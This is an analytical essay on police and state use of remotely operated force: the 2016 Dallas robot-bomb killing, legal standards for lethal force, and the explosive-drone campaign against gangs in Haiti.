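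The evidence on whether Tasers replace guns is mixed. In a randomised training experiment, Sousa, Ready and Ault (2010) found that officers with Tasers were less likely to fire a gun in a simulated confrontation. Ferdik and colleagues (2014) compared American police agencies and found fewer fatal shootings where Taser policies were more permissive, but agencies differ in many other ways. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) found that after Chicago gave Tasers to ordinary patrol officers in 2010, fewer officers were injured, but there was no evidence that police fired their guns less. The Chicago result deserves the most weight because it comes from real encounters before and after a change in policy. However, shootings are rare, so the study could have missed a modest reduction.

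Drones could replace gunfire better than Tasers have. An officer with a Taser has to stand within a few metres of the suspect, so if the suspect has a gun, the officer will usually draw his own. A drone pilot in another building can try pepper gel first because he won't be shot if it fails. Marston also told KERA News that hampering the gunman makes an arriving officer less likely to make a mistake, and he argued to the Dallas Observer that drones are less militarising than having armed officers everywhere. These arguments are persuasive when the target is already shooting people, but they don't support using the same drones on a shoplifter or a crowd.

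The fourth claim therefore depends on where police use the drones. Extra force against people who pose no serious threat would be hard to justify even if the drones occasionally prevented a shooting. A rule allowing drone force only where an officer could lawfully shoot would avoid most of that harm, and Axon's board rejected a trial with a similar rule. The British experience is a reason to doubt that such a rule would last.

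Drones might also replace school officers. According to Police1, the company has offered its drones to Texas schools that struggle to hire armed officers, as a cheaper alternative, and Georgia plans to test them in schools with and without officers. A school officer can calm a fight, recognise a pupil in trouble and open a door. If a school replaces its officer with drones, a comparison of the two should include the cases the officer would have settled without force.

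## Killing a suspect by remote-controlled robot

The only documented case of American police using a robot to kill someone is that of Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran who had shot five police officers dead in Dallas on July 7, 2016. Officers put a pound of plastic explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to him and detonated the explosive. The facts favoured the police about as strongly as they could, so the case is useful for working out which of those facts a police force would need to justify doing this again.

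### The standoff at El Centro College

About 800 people marched through downtown Dallas that evening to protest against police killings of Black men in Louisiana and Minnesota. At around 9 p.m. Johnson parked outside El Centro College and opened fire with a rifle on officers at a nearby junction, killing Patrick Zamarripa, Michael Krol and Lorne Ahrens. He then shot Brent Thompson, a transit officer, from behind. Johnson, who had also been wounded, went into the college, climbed to the second floor and killed Sergeant Michael Smith through a window. The attack injured nine other officers and two civilians.

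The fullest account of what followed comes from WFAA, a Dallas television station that asked for the police file in 2018 and got most of the video only in 2021. Officers followed Johnson's blood to a second-floor hallway, where he fired at them from around a corner and shouted "No surrender!" His bullets went through the plasterboard walls, so the officers had very little solid cover.

A police negotiator, Larry Gordon, talked to Johnson from about 30 feet away. Gordon recalled in Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* that he kept moving as he spoke so that Johnson could not aim at his voice. When Gordon offered him a chance to speak to television crews, Johnson replied, "I've said enough with this rifle."

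The police chief, David Brown, explained his decision three days later on CNN's *State of the Union* (2016). Johnson was hidden behind a brick corner, and a sniper would have had to step into the open to get a clear shot. The talks were making no progress, and Brown feared that Johnson would charge and kill more officers. Before leaving for a press conference, he told the SWAT team to have a plan for ending the standoff by the time he came back. Brown said the negotiation had lasted about two hours, while Gordon says four. Both may be right, since Gordon kept talking while his colleagues moved the robot into position.

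The team rejected a .50-calibre rifle as too dangerous to fire inside a college, and entry through the ceiling or down the outside of the building as too dangerous for the officers. Senior Corporal Jeremy Borchardt and others then proposed using the robot, and the plan took 15 or 20 minutes to work out. Brown approved it. He told the bomb technicians, "Don't blow up the building," according to the Miami Herald's *Dallas chief 'would use any tool at my disposal'*.

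The officers steadied the charge on the robot with a book from the college library. Someone, presumably on the police side, had told Johnson that the robot was carrying a phone. Borchardt drove the robot down the hall by remote control and watched through its camera. He saw Johnson crouch with his rifle up and then almost lie down in front of the robot, apparently expecting officers to rush in behind it. Borchardt pressed the detonator twice, but nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, another officer pressed a backup detonator and the charge exploded.

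CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) suggested that police had probably moved the robot quietly up to a wall so that Johnson would not notice it. But according to Borchardt, Johnson saw the robot coming, and his account is better evidence because he was watching the screen.

### Which robot the police used

The robot was almost certainly an Andros Mark V-A1. The Dallas police department confirmed that model on its Twitter account on July 11, according to Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect*, and Brown gave CNN the same model, with a purchase year of 2008 and a price of $151,000. On July 9 the police had called it a "Remotec Model F-5", according to 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016), and older photographs of the department's robots seemed to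 show an F6A or F6B. The robot weighs 790 pounds (358 kg) and survived the blast with minor damage to its arm.

The purchase date is also disputed. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* used screenshots of social-media posts to date the robot to May 2016, and described it as military surplus. But Fortune (2016) found a 2008 city document with plans to buy a Remotec robot for up to $207,671. Dallas police had separately obtained surplus military robots for $10,000 each, which may explain the confusion.

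The only training material that police gave MuckRock was a seven-slide presentation from 2003 that did not mention using a robot against a person. The officers who killed Johnson were therefore improvising, with no written rule on who could order such an attack or when to call it off.

### The grand jury

A Dallas County grand jury declined to charge the officers on January 31, 2018 (KERA News, 2018). The district attorney said the case went before a grand jury because every police shooting must (CBS News, *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*).

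The grand jury's decision is a weak guide to whether the tactic was right. Grand juries meet in secret, give no reasons, and decide only whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a crime. An indictment was also unlikely from the start, because Texas law allows an officer to use deadly force when he reasonably believes it is immediately necessary to arrest someone who has used deadly force.

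Brown promised on CNN to release the recorded negotiations once his staff transcribed them. When the grand jury finished 18 months later, the authorities were still withholding the transcripts, along with ballistic reports and other evidence.

### Other cases

Experts consulted by The Texas Tribune (2016) could find no earlier case of police killing someone with a robot. Neither could the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which also noted that police rarely use explosives to kill. Atherton argued in *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?* that this use of explosives was the more important novelty. American police have many lethal weapons, but these do not normally include explosives meant for people.

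Atherton's main precedent is from Philadelphia, where police in 1985 dropped two small bombs from a helicopter onto a house occupied by the radical group MOVE. The resulting fire killed eleven people, five of them children, and burned down about 65 neighbouring houses. Other departments did not start dropping bombs from their helicopters, and Atherton thought police might likewise treat Dallas as a strange one-off.

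The closest case since then was in Dixmont, Maine. On June 28, 2018, police went to the home of Michael Grendell, 61, after a neighbour reported that Grendell had shot at him the day before. Grendell says he was having a mental health crisis, according to the Sun Journal. After about 20 hours, state police used a robot to set off an explosive at the house. The building collapsed and Grendell walked out, the Bangor Daily News (2018) reported. Police then shot him twice, and he survived.

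Accounts differ on whether he came out holding a rifle or picked up a gun once outside. According to WGAN's *Robot Bomb-House*, police said they had needed to protect themselves from his bullets and used the explosive to draw him out. But an explosion that brings down a house with someone inside is likely to kill that person, so police should treat it as lethal force even when they hope he will walk out.

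Grendell pleaded no contest to criminal threatening and reckless conduct. Prosecutors dropped a charge of attempted murder, and he served no time beyond the 38 days he had already spent in a psychiatric hospital. He sued 18 members of the state police and a member of the attorney general's office, seeking an order barring the police from bombing or shooting anyone again, according to the Bangor Daily News (2019). His lawyers wanted $120 million. He settled for $400,000, the most that Maine law allows, the Bangor Daily News (2022) reported. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the police could lawfully blow up an occupied house.

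The Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023) reports that the tactic has not spread among American police since then, partly because the robots are expensive and partly because police would seldom want to blow one up. Dallas police have kept the option, and San Francisco's supervisors approved a similar one in 2022. Police in Haiti have gone much further, using explosive drones against gangs.

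### The rules on lethal force

The main international standard is the United Nations Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990. It is not a treaty, though human rights courts rely on it. Principle 9 allows police to use firearms against people in three situations:

- to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury
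- to prevent a particularly serious crime that involves a grave threat to life
- to arrest someone who presents such a danger and is resisting, or to stop him escaping

In each of these cases, Principle 9 allows police to shoot only if less extreme means would not be enough. They may kill on purpose only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Principle 10 requires them to give a clear warning and time to obey it, unless that would endanger someone or obviously be pointless. Both principles refer to firearms, but it would be absurd if police could avoid them by using a bomb instead.

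Principle 9 contains two separate rules. Necessity means that police may use force only if nothing less harmful would work. Imminence means that the threat must be about to be carried out. A man asleep beside a loaded rifle may be very dangerous, but he poses no imminent threat. If a man is swinging an iron bar at an officer, the threat is imminent, but shooting him is unnecessary if the officer can step back and close a steel door.

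American constitutional law regulates the same issue more loosely. Killing a suspect is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, so it must be reasonable, and the Supreme Court has explained what that means in three decisions.

*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned a Memphis officer who shot an unarmed fifteen-year-old in the back of the head as he climbed a fence to escape after a burglary. The Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless this is necessary to stop him and they have good reason to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. They should also warn him where feasible.

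In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), officers had handcuffed and injured a diabetic man after mistaking the effects of an insulin reaction for suspicious behaviour. The Court told judges to assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. Judges should consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing.

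*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) began with a traffic stop near Houston over unpaid tolls. When the driver, Ashtian Barnes, started to pull away, the officer jumped onto the door sill and fatally shot him. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered only the two seconds in which the officer was clinging to the car. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and held that judges must consider everything that led up to the shooting. It left open whether it counts against an officer that he helped to create the danger.

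None of these decisions requires police to choose the least harmful method available, which is the biggest difference from Principle 9. Some state laws are more exact. California, for instance, defines a threat as imminent when a person has the ability, opportunity and apparent intent to immediately cause death or serious injury, and fear of future harm alone is not enough.

A long standoff can still end in an imminent threat. In February 2025, three officers shot and killed a man in Portage Lake, Maine, after a 12-hour siege. The state's attorney general concluded that the officers reasonably believed he was about to fire at them or their colleagues, according to The County's *State finds police justified in fatally shooting Portage man in February standoff* (2025). That conclusion depended on the danger at the moment they fired.

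Officers who use unreasonable force are not always liable. Qualified immunity protects them from damages unless earlier decisions had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. In a case about a fatal shooting by Boston police in 2020, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the officers' conduct reasonable and held separately that they had immunity. Since courts have hardly considered explosive robots, police who misused one could probably make a strong claim to immunity.

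### The case for the Dallas killing

The defence of what the Dallas police did comes down to a short argument:

1. When the charge went off, police could lawfully have shot Johnson.
2. If police may lawfully kill someone, their choice of weapon does not affect whether the killing is lawful.
3. So police could lawfully kill Johnson with a robot.

The argument that police could lawfully have shot him is strong. He had killed five people, had repeatedly fired at officers during the standoff, was still armed, and said he wanted to kill more. If an officer had suddenly gotten a clear view of him crouching with his rifle raised, few courts would have faulted the officer for firing.

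The threat could still be imminent even though Brown had time to hold a press conference and the team had time to build a bomb, because an armed man who fires at people at unpredictable intervals is a continuing threat. A police sniper may wait an hour for a clear shot at such a man without making the shot unlawful. But after a delay, officers have a duty to check again that the threat remains before they use force. Brown approved the killing before the robot set off, so it was justified only if Johnson was still a threat when it arrived. Borchardt's view of the raised rifle is therefore the most important evidence in the case.

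*Barnes v. Felix* would let a court consider the whole night. That would mostly help the police, since Johnson had hours to give up. But the court could also consider the ruse about the phone and Brown's demand for a plan to end the standoff by the time he returned.

The claim that the weapon makes no difference is only partly right. The ACLU largely accepts it, saying the law generally treats a remote-controlled robot, a gun and a fist alike when they are used to kill, except for weapons that cause extreme suffering or are so unreliable that they are likely to hurt other people. But the weapon can also affect whether the killing was necessary. A robot that can deliver a bomb to a suspect can probably deliver something less deadly, which officers crouching in a hallway can't do. The weapon also affects whether the suspect can surrender in time. The claim is true only when the weapon adds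 no danger to others, takes away no real chance to surrender, and leaves no less deadly option unused. The real disagreement between critics and defenders of the Dallas killing is over whether it met those conditions.

### Objections to the Dallas killing

A robot's operator is usually in no danger from the suspect and so cannot claim self-defence, but the law also allows police to defend other people. That could apply in Dallas, where Gordon was still talking to Johnson as the robot approached, and plasterboard would not have stopped a bullet. The case for killing a suspect is much weaker when everyone has moved out of range, because the operator can then wait to see what he does and risks only the robot.

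A bomb, unlike a gun, cannot be used to stop a man without killing him. Police shoot to stop a threat, and some people survive, as Grendell did. A man who falls and drops his gun is no longer a lawful target, and officers should then give him first aid. A pound of C-4 detonated a few feet away gives him no chance to drop his gun or receive first aid. Police in Dallas meant to kill Johnson, so the stricter part of Principle 9 applies to them.

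The explosion can also hurt others. Matt Barnett, an explosives expert who demonstrated a similar charge for CNN, said that fragments are usually the main cause of death and that the blast does more harm in an enclosed space. By standard blast formulas, a pound of C-4 in the open produces a pressure of roughly 10 kilopascals at 30 feet, well below the 35 or so that can burst an eardrum. But walls channel a blast along a hallway, so officers at that distance would have needed to take cover.

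The police did not warn Johnson about the bomb, and someone told him the robot was bringing a phone. Officers had repeatedly ordered him to put down his gun and come out, and one told him it was not going to end well. A specific warning would probably have led him to shoot at the robot or run at the officers, so a warning was not feasible under *Garner*. The ruse is harder to excuse, even though police may lie to suspects. Carrying phones is one of the most useful peaceful jobs robots do in standoffs, and a barricaded man who knows about Dallas has good reason not to let the next robot near him.

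Whether Johnson could have surrendered is less clear. He could have called out to Gordon, who was within earshot, and Johnson had been refusing to give up for hours. But he almost lay down in front of the robot, which in other circumstances would be a way to surrender. Borchardt had to interpret the movement through a camera. His reading was reasonable given the raised rifle, though a robot's camera might not show whether a man lying down still has his finger on a trigger. The two failed attempts at detonation gave Johnson a few more seconds to surrender and the police time to stop. However, two officers held detonators, and WFAA's account does not make clear whether the one who set off the charge was watching the camera feed. If Johnson had thrown his rifle away after the second failure, both officers would have had to see it, or someone would have had to reach both of them with an order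 to stop.

The most serious objection is that police might have been able to wait or use tear gas instead. When CNN's Jake Tapper asked Brown whether gas could have worked, Brown did not say, and replied that critics were judging from a place of safety. WFAA's list of the options that officers rejected does not include gas. The robot's maker sold a gas dispenser for this model, but CNN could not establish whether Dallas had one.

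There are good reasons to doubt that gas would have worked. It does not reliably stop a determined person, and it might have driven the suspect to charge down the hallway or fire blindly through the walls. But it might equally have forced him out of his corner and into view, where he would have had a last chance to drop his rifle and officers could have shot him if he raised it.

Waiting was riskier in Dallas than in most sieges. Johnson had already killed a man in the street from a second-floor window, so police would have had to keep the streets below empty as well as hold the hallway. They might have fallen back to the concrete stairwells, but that would have given him more of the building. But he was bleeding and alone, and he would have needed sleep eventually.

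Johnson had also said that there were bombs. Joe Pappalardo, then the Dallas Observer's editor, argued against waiting him out on this ground, because an explosion might have endangered any officer who came close. Later searches of downtown found no planted explosives, although police said they found bomb-making materials at his home. Under *Graham*, the legal test depends on what officers reasonably believed that night. But a belief that Johnson was carrying explosives was also a reason not to set off a charge beside him, since it could have detonated them too.

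Judging by the public record, the killing was probably lawful under American law. It is less certain that it met Principle 9. Police have never publicly explained why they could not use gas or fall back, and without that explanation it is hard to call the killing strictly unavoidable. Gordon, who had spent the night trying to save Johnson's life, thinks it was the right decision. He believes Johnson had come to die and would have killed others. His view deserves weight because he listened to Johnson for four hours, but the bomb also protected him and the colleagues next to him.

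### A gun at a hostage's head

When a man is holding a gun to a hostage's head, the threat could hardly be more imminent, and no rule prevents police from killing him if that is the only way to save the hostage. But an explosive would be useless, because it would kill the hostage too.

In July 2019 officers in Fort Worth, Texas, found that a gunman was using a child as a shield. They pulled back to the car park, where he fired at them. While he was watching the car park, SWAT officers broke through the apartment door and shot him in the head, according to Police Magazine's *Texas Police Release Body-Cam Footage of Officers Under Fire* (2019).

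A gun on a robot would be more selective than a bomb, but delay would make it dangerous. If the video arrives a fifth of a second late, a head moving at half a metre a second has already shifted by 10 centimetres, more than half its width. Sending the command to fire adds further delay. In such a case, a robot is more useful for distracting the suspect or for showing officers on camera exactly where the child is.

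### A gunman who can be waited out

An armed and furious man may not be an imminent threat to anyone if he is alone in a house, the neighbours have left and officers are behind solid cover. If he is not, police have no basis for killing him by robot, even if he has already killed someone. His earlier violence is a reason for police to arrest him and to expect more violence, but punishing him is not their job. In Dallas, Johnson's five murders justified lethal force only because they showed that he was likely to kill again.

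Dixmont was much closer to this situation than to Dallas. Grendell was in his own home in a small rural town, and reports of the case mention no hostage. If he was firing at officers, they were in danger while they stayed within range. Central questions at a trial would have included whether they could have moved back or brought in armoured vehicles, and whether he could still have reached his neighbours.

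American law doesn't clearly require police to wait. But waiting usually does little harm when nobody else is inside, and forcing a confrontation can create the danger police are trying to avoid. *Gunman Comes Out Shooting at Calif. Deputies after Hourslong Standoff* describes a siege in which deputies sent a camera robot into a house. The man saw the robot and barricaded himself further inside. Deputies later tried to flush him out, and he came out shooting.

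Police cannot always keep waiting. A suspect who has been quiet for ten hours may start firing through the walls, and officers who have prepared for this may then use lethal force. They should prepare for it without deciding in advance that it will happen.

### A gunman who shoots only the robot

If a barricaded man fires only at the police robot, killing him to save it would be disproportionate, however much the robot cost. *Katko v. Briney*, the Iowa case about a shotgun rigged to guard an empty farmhouse, shows the general American rule that people may not use deadly force merely to protect property. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, point out that a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself. They sort cases by what the threat is, who does the protecting and what is protected. An officer who killed the man to save the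 robot would be a human protecting property from a human.

Texas is a partial exception, because its law lets people use deadly force in some circumstances to stop others damaging property at night. But *Garner* still binds police there, so such a law would not allow them to kill a man for shooting a $151,000 machine.

Zhu and colleagues wrote mainly about people defending themselves against delivery and security robots on the street. They argue that someone who reasonably believes a robot is about to hurt him may destroy it, even if he turns out to be wrong, and that courts should allow for how little most people know about robots. Applying this to a police siege extends their argument. A man who knows that police have come to arrest him generally has no right to shoot at their equipment. But a man who wakes to find a strange machine in his bedroom may honestly believe he is under attack,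 which is a good reason for police to announce themselves over the speaker before the robot goes in.

A suspect who shoots at a robot still shows that his gun works and that he is willing to fire it, and a bullet that misses the robot may pass through a wall. If officers or neighbours are in the line of fire, the shots threaten them, and police may respond to that threat. If no one is, the shots are a reason to keep people back and perhaps send another robot.

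Police could abuse this reasoning by sending a robot in to draw fire and then treating the shots as grounds to kill. The Supreme Court has not decided how much such provocation counts against the police. A police department can address the problem now by adopting a rule that damage to a robot never justifies lethal force and that officers must identify the person in danger. A wounded hostage on a sled behind the robot would meet that requirement, since anyone firing at the robot would also be firing at the hostage.

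## Counter-terrorism between policing and war

Police may kill a gunman only because of the threat he poses at that moment, whereas soldiers at war may kill an enemy fighter in his sleep because he is a fighter. Counter-terrorism units carry many of the same weapons as soldiers, and their governments often describe their work as war, but most are police dealing with suspects. Which rules apply determines whether a government may send a drone to kill a man who is threatening nobody at the time.

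Since March 2025, a government task force in Haiti has used explosive drones against criminal gangs, killing more than a thousand people. Human Rights Watch knows of no other place where anyone has repeatedly used explosive quadcopters (small four-rotor drones) for law enforcement.

### Whom the state may kill

Law-enforcement rules apply everywhere and at all times. The law of armed conflict applies only during an armed conflict, and human rights law continues to apply alongside it. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's expert on counter-terrorism and human rights, told a panel on armed drones that the two bodies of law overlap, according to UN Geneva (2014). Their rules on killing, however, are very different.

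| Question | Law-enforcement rules | Law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may the state kill on purpose? | A person who is an imminent threat to life, if nothing less would stop him | Enemy fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting |
| Does it matter what he is doing? | Yes, when the officer fires | Not for a fighter, unless he has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight |
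| Must the state try to arrest him? | Yes, where it can | Generally no |
| What about bystanders? | Police must plan the operation to keep them safe | An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage |

In guidance from 2009, the ICRC said that in conflicts within a country, only members of an armed group whose continuous job is to fight count as fighters. On that view, the group's cook or bookkeeper is still a civilian. The United States defines membership more broadly.

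The police rules on force normally protect suspected terrorists too. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, believing that they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None of them had a weapon or a detonator. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed in the danger. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, because the authorities could have stopped the suspects at the border and had passed their guesses to the soldiers as if they were facts. The same reasoning would apply to the people who brief a drone pilot.

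### When violence becomes an armed conflict

A government cannot bring the law of armed conflict into force by declaring a war on crime. The usual test for whether fighting inside a country counts as an armed conflict comes from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which in the *Tadić* case (1995) required "protracted armed violence" between the authorities and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Lawyers split this test into two conditions, and the facts must meet both.

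The first is intensity. Courts look at how often the two sides fight and for how long, what weapons they use, how many people die or flee, and whether the state has had to call in its army. The second is organisation. The group needs commanders who can plan operations and enforce discipline, because without them it could not apply the rules of war. A riot has no organisation, so it does not meet the second criterion however violent it is. A small terrorist cell may be well organised, but one bombing rarely amounts to protracted violence.

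The 1977 Second Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions has more detailed rules but a higher threshold for applying them. The armed group must also control enough territory to mount sustained military operations, and it must be fighting the state's armed forces.

Calling a group terrorist meets neither condition. A terrorist listing is a decision by a government or the UN Security Council that lets states freeze a group's money and prosecute its supporters. Officials can list a group that has never fought a battle. In May 2025 the United States listed two Haitian groups on the same day, the gang coalition Viv Ansanm and the rural gang Gran Grif. Lawyers at the Geneva Academy's War Watch project later concluded that Viv Ansanm was a party to an armed conflict, but they could not conclude the same about Gran Grif from the information available.

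The United States has gone further and treated the terrorist label as if it created an armed conflict. In September 2025 it began bombing boats that it said were smuggling drugs for groups it had listed as terrorist, and the administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said the strikes violated human rights law. He had the better argument, because smuggling cocaine is not an armed attack on the American military, however many people the drug kills.

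Even a large terrorist attack can remain a police matter. In 2004 gunmen took more than 1,100 hostages at a school in Beslan, southern Russia, and over 330 people died. Russian forces fired tank guns, grenade launchers and flamethrowers at the building while hostages were still inside. In *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights judged the Russian forces by the police standard and found that using such weapons had made the force far greater than absolutely necessary.

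### How the drone campaign in Haiti works

Haiti's prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, set up the task force that runs the campaign. It combines Haitian police with nearly 200 foreign contractors, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). The contractors work for Vectus Global, a private military company run by Blackwater founder Erik Prince. The US ambassador confirmed that Haiti's contract with Vectus covers quadcopters and "experienced fighters", according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. Vectus has a State Department licence to export military services.

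The pilot wears closed goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, and steers the drone until it explodes. A quadcopter can fly between buildings and follow a person or a moving car. The video is live and detailed throughout, so the pilot has much more information than someone dropping a bomb from a plane.

Human Rights Watch counted 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. They killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738. The deadliest operation killed 57 people. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to any gang. The number of operations rose from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and 21 January.

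Researchers reached the total by comparing data collected by organisations working in Haiti. They checked a few cases themselves by interviewing relatives of victims of two strikes, along with doctors and community leaders, and by analysing seven videos, four of which they traced to exact places in Port-au-Prince. The videos show drones hitting vehicles and people. Some of the people are armed, but none is being violent or seems about to be. Seven videos cannot show what happened in all 141 operations, and people are more likely to share some kinds of footage than others.

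The figure for bystanders is probably the least reliable, and is best read as a minimum. The 60 people known not to be gang members make up about 5 per cent of the dead, but somebody had to decide who belonged to a gang, often in neighbourhoods that outsiders could not safely enter. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians, though gang members have an obvious reason to say this, and some families may too.

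Drone operations in Haiti killed an average of 8.8 people each, and an operation may use several drones. Il Post's estimate of about eight deaths per drone may therefore be too high. Il Post compared that estimate with Ukraine, where a similar drone usually kills one person, and suggested that Haiti's crowded streets might explain the difference.

### The strike on 20 September 2025

The worst documented case was in Simon Pelé, a poor and crowded neighbourhood of the capital controlled by a gang of the same name. The gang's leader, Albert Steevenson, known as Djouma, was about to give presents to children at a recreation complex for his birthday. Many families there depend on gang handouts because the area has no school, clinic or sanitation. A drone exploded nearby and killed ten people who did not belong to the gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12.

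Under law-enforcement rules, there was no basis for killing the man there, let alone for using an explosive next to children. He was preparing to hand out presents and was not about to kill anyone, whatever he had done the week before.

Under the law of armed conflict, Djouma could have been a lawful target if his gang was a party to the conflict and he was one of its fighters or commanders. But the attackers would still have had to weigh his death against the expected harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if it became clear that the harm would be excessive. They would also have had to consider striking at another time. Gang leaders commonly hold such parties, and the pilot had live video. Unless the drone went astray, it is hard to see how the strike could have been lawful even in a war.

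### Whether Haiti is at war with the gangs

The best case for calling the violence in Haiti a war is in the Lieber Institute's *Haiti's Gang Violence and the Armed Conflict Threshold* (2026), by five academic lawyers who had worked on the War Watch assessment. They argue that the violence is plainly intense enough for an armed conflict, with more than 5,600 killings in 2024 and about 1.3 million people driven from their homes by June 2025. As evidence of organisation, they point out that Viv Ansanm has sub-commanders, shared funds, and a leader and spokesman, Jimmy Chérizier, and that it controls an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of Port-au-Prince. On 29 February 2024 its gangs launched a coordinated attack on state institutions while the prime minister was in Nairobi to arrange for a foreign police force.

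Their conclusion would make drone attacks on the coalition's fighters lawful in principle. It would also mean that gang attacks on Haitian soldiers do not in themselves break the law of war, though they remain crimes under Haitian law. Governments tend to overlook this second consequence when they talk about war.

The five lawyers treat the government's use of armed drones as a sign that the violence in Haiti had become intense enough to count as war. This evidence is circular. Courts do consider the weapons both sides use, but if they relied heavily on that factor, a government could gain wider powers to kill simply by using a deadlier weapon. Haiti's death toll is enough to show the required intensity without it.

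The main dispute is over how organised the gangs are. In March 2026 two gang alliances fought for five days, and 72 people died, according to the *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) by BINUH, the UN's political office in the country. Kraze Baryè and 400 Mawozo, both usually counted as members of Viv Ansanm, were on opposite sides. Fighting between rival gangs killed another 463 people between April and June, according to BINUH's *Haiti* (2026). The five lawyers acknowledge occasional infighting, but a coalition whose members kill each other in these numbers may not have a command that can enforce discipline. The 1977 protocol is also difficult to apply because it refers to the state's armed forces, while police and contractors have done most of the state's fighting, although the army has become more involved.

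UN bodies have treated Haiti as a place where police rules apply. The Security Council resolution that created the Gang Suppression Force, the international mission now deploying there, mentions human rights law but not the law of armed conflict. In autumn 2025 Türk told the Human Rights Council that most of the drone strikes were "likely unlawful", as Farge reported for Reuters. In its next report, in March 2026, his office concluded that "some, or even most" of the drone and helicopter operations could be targeted killings, because they seemed to be planned attacks on people identified in advance. The office also stressed that Haiti is responsible for the actions of its contractors as well as its police, according to UN Geneva's *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach*.

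While it is unclear how organised the coalition is, applying the rules of policing is safer, because a government that wrongly applies the rules of war kills people it should have arrested. The five lawyers accept that if Haiti is not at war, the strikes would probably be unlawful killings.

Even if Haiti is at war, "gang member" is too wide a category of target. Up to half of Viv Ansanm's members are thought to be children, and the UN reports that boys in the gangs may do no more than carry messages or collect extortion money. In August 2026, at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16, whom a gang had forced to join, died in fighting with security forces in Gressier, according to Africa Global Village's *Haiti*. In war, a child who is shooting at soldiers can be a lawful target, but a boy who carries messages usually isn't, and his death could easily be counted as a gang member's.

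### What the pilots did not change

Human Rights Watch found that human operators controlled both the flight and the explosive on all these drones. The drones were therefore not autonomous weapons under any of the usual definitions, and a treaty banning such weapons would not have stopped the strikes.

A pilot can see a man clearly, follow him for several minutes and choose exactly when to hit him, and still have no legal ground for killing him. Under police rules, that depends on whether he was about to take a life and whether anything less would have stopped him. If the UN is right that the task force chose many of its targets in advance, someone had largely decided to kill them before take-off, and the pilot's job was to find the right man. Between January and March 2026, for example, a drone attacked the home of the gang leader who controlled the district of Canaan.

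Surrender is another problem. Both bodies of law protect someone who gives himself up, but when a small drone is a few seconds from impact, nobody is there to take his gun. In Dallas, a negotiator was at least within earshot.

It is also unclear who is accountable for the pilots. In *Haiti*, Amnesty International asks the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework, and Human Rights Watch asks them to explain the chain of command. By the end of March 2026, BINUH had heard of no investigation into any death or injury that the police or the company had caused in these operations. In one case it described, a drone fell into a yard in Martissant on 11 March and badly injured two girls who lived there, aged seven and nine, one of whom lost a foot. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued at the 2014 panel that failing to investigate an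 alleged execution is itself a violation of human rights.

### The government's account and the figures since January 2026

The Haitian government has defended the campaign mostly by pointing to its results. Fils-Aimé, the police and Vectus did not answer Human Rights Watch's requests for comment. VOI's *UN Human Rights Chief Says Use Of Drones By Haiti* reports that after Türk's criticism in 2025, Haiti's ambassador in Geneva, Ann-Kathryne Lassègue, replied that "nothing is perfect" and that the government was doing what it could, but did not directly address the drones. The Jamaica Observer's *Haitian gang leader killed as security forces intensify operations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 security forces killed Mathias Saintil, who led a gang in the Cité Soleil slum, and that the prime minister wrote "One less gang leader" on social media.

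On 19 November police raided Martissant, on the main road south from the capital. In policing, a suspect is someone to arrest, but the police said they had killed at least 34 suspected gang members in the raid and that no civilian was harmed. Vectus personnel took part, and local media reported the use of explosive drones. Nobody had independently confirmed the police account, according to Inquisitr's *Haiti police say Martissant raid killed at least 34 suspected gang members* (2026).

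There is some evidence that the drones have helped. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that they had let police take a mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, where gangs had killed 164 civilians in July and August. He nodded resignedly when asked whether drones also did some good, but he doubted that the security forces had enough people to hold what they took. UN findings support him, as gang members driven out of the Bel Air and La Saline districts in earlier operations had begun to return by September.

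The UN's quarterly figures are another reason to be cautious about the campaign's critics. Between January and March 2026, ground operations killed or injured 930 people, about a third of them residents with no gang ties. Drones, and perhaps helicopters, killed or injured another 673, a figure reached by subtracting the ground operations from the total for all security operations. About a tenth of those 673 were residents. By these figures, a drone with a live camera is less dangerous to bystanders than police firing rifles in narrow streets, provided the UN's sources distinguished gang members from residents equally well in both kinds of operation. The other nine-tenths were not necessarily lawful targets.

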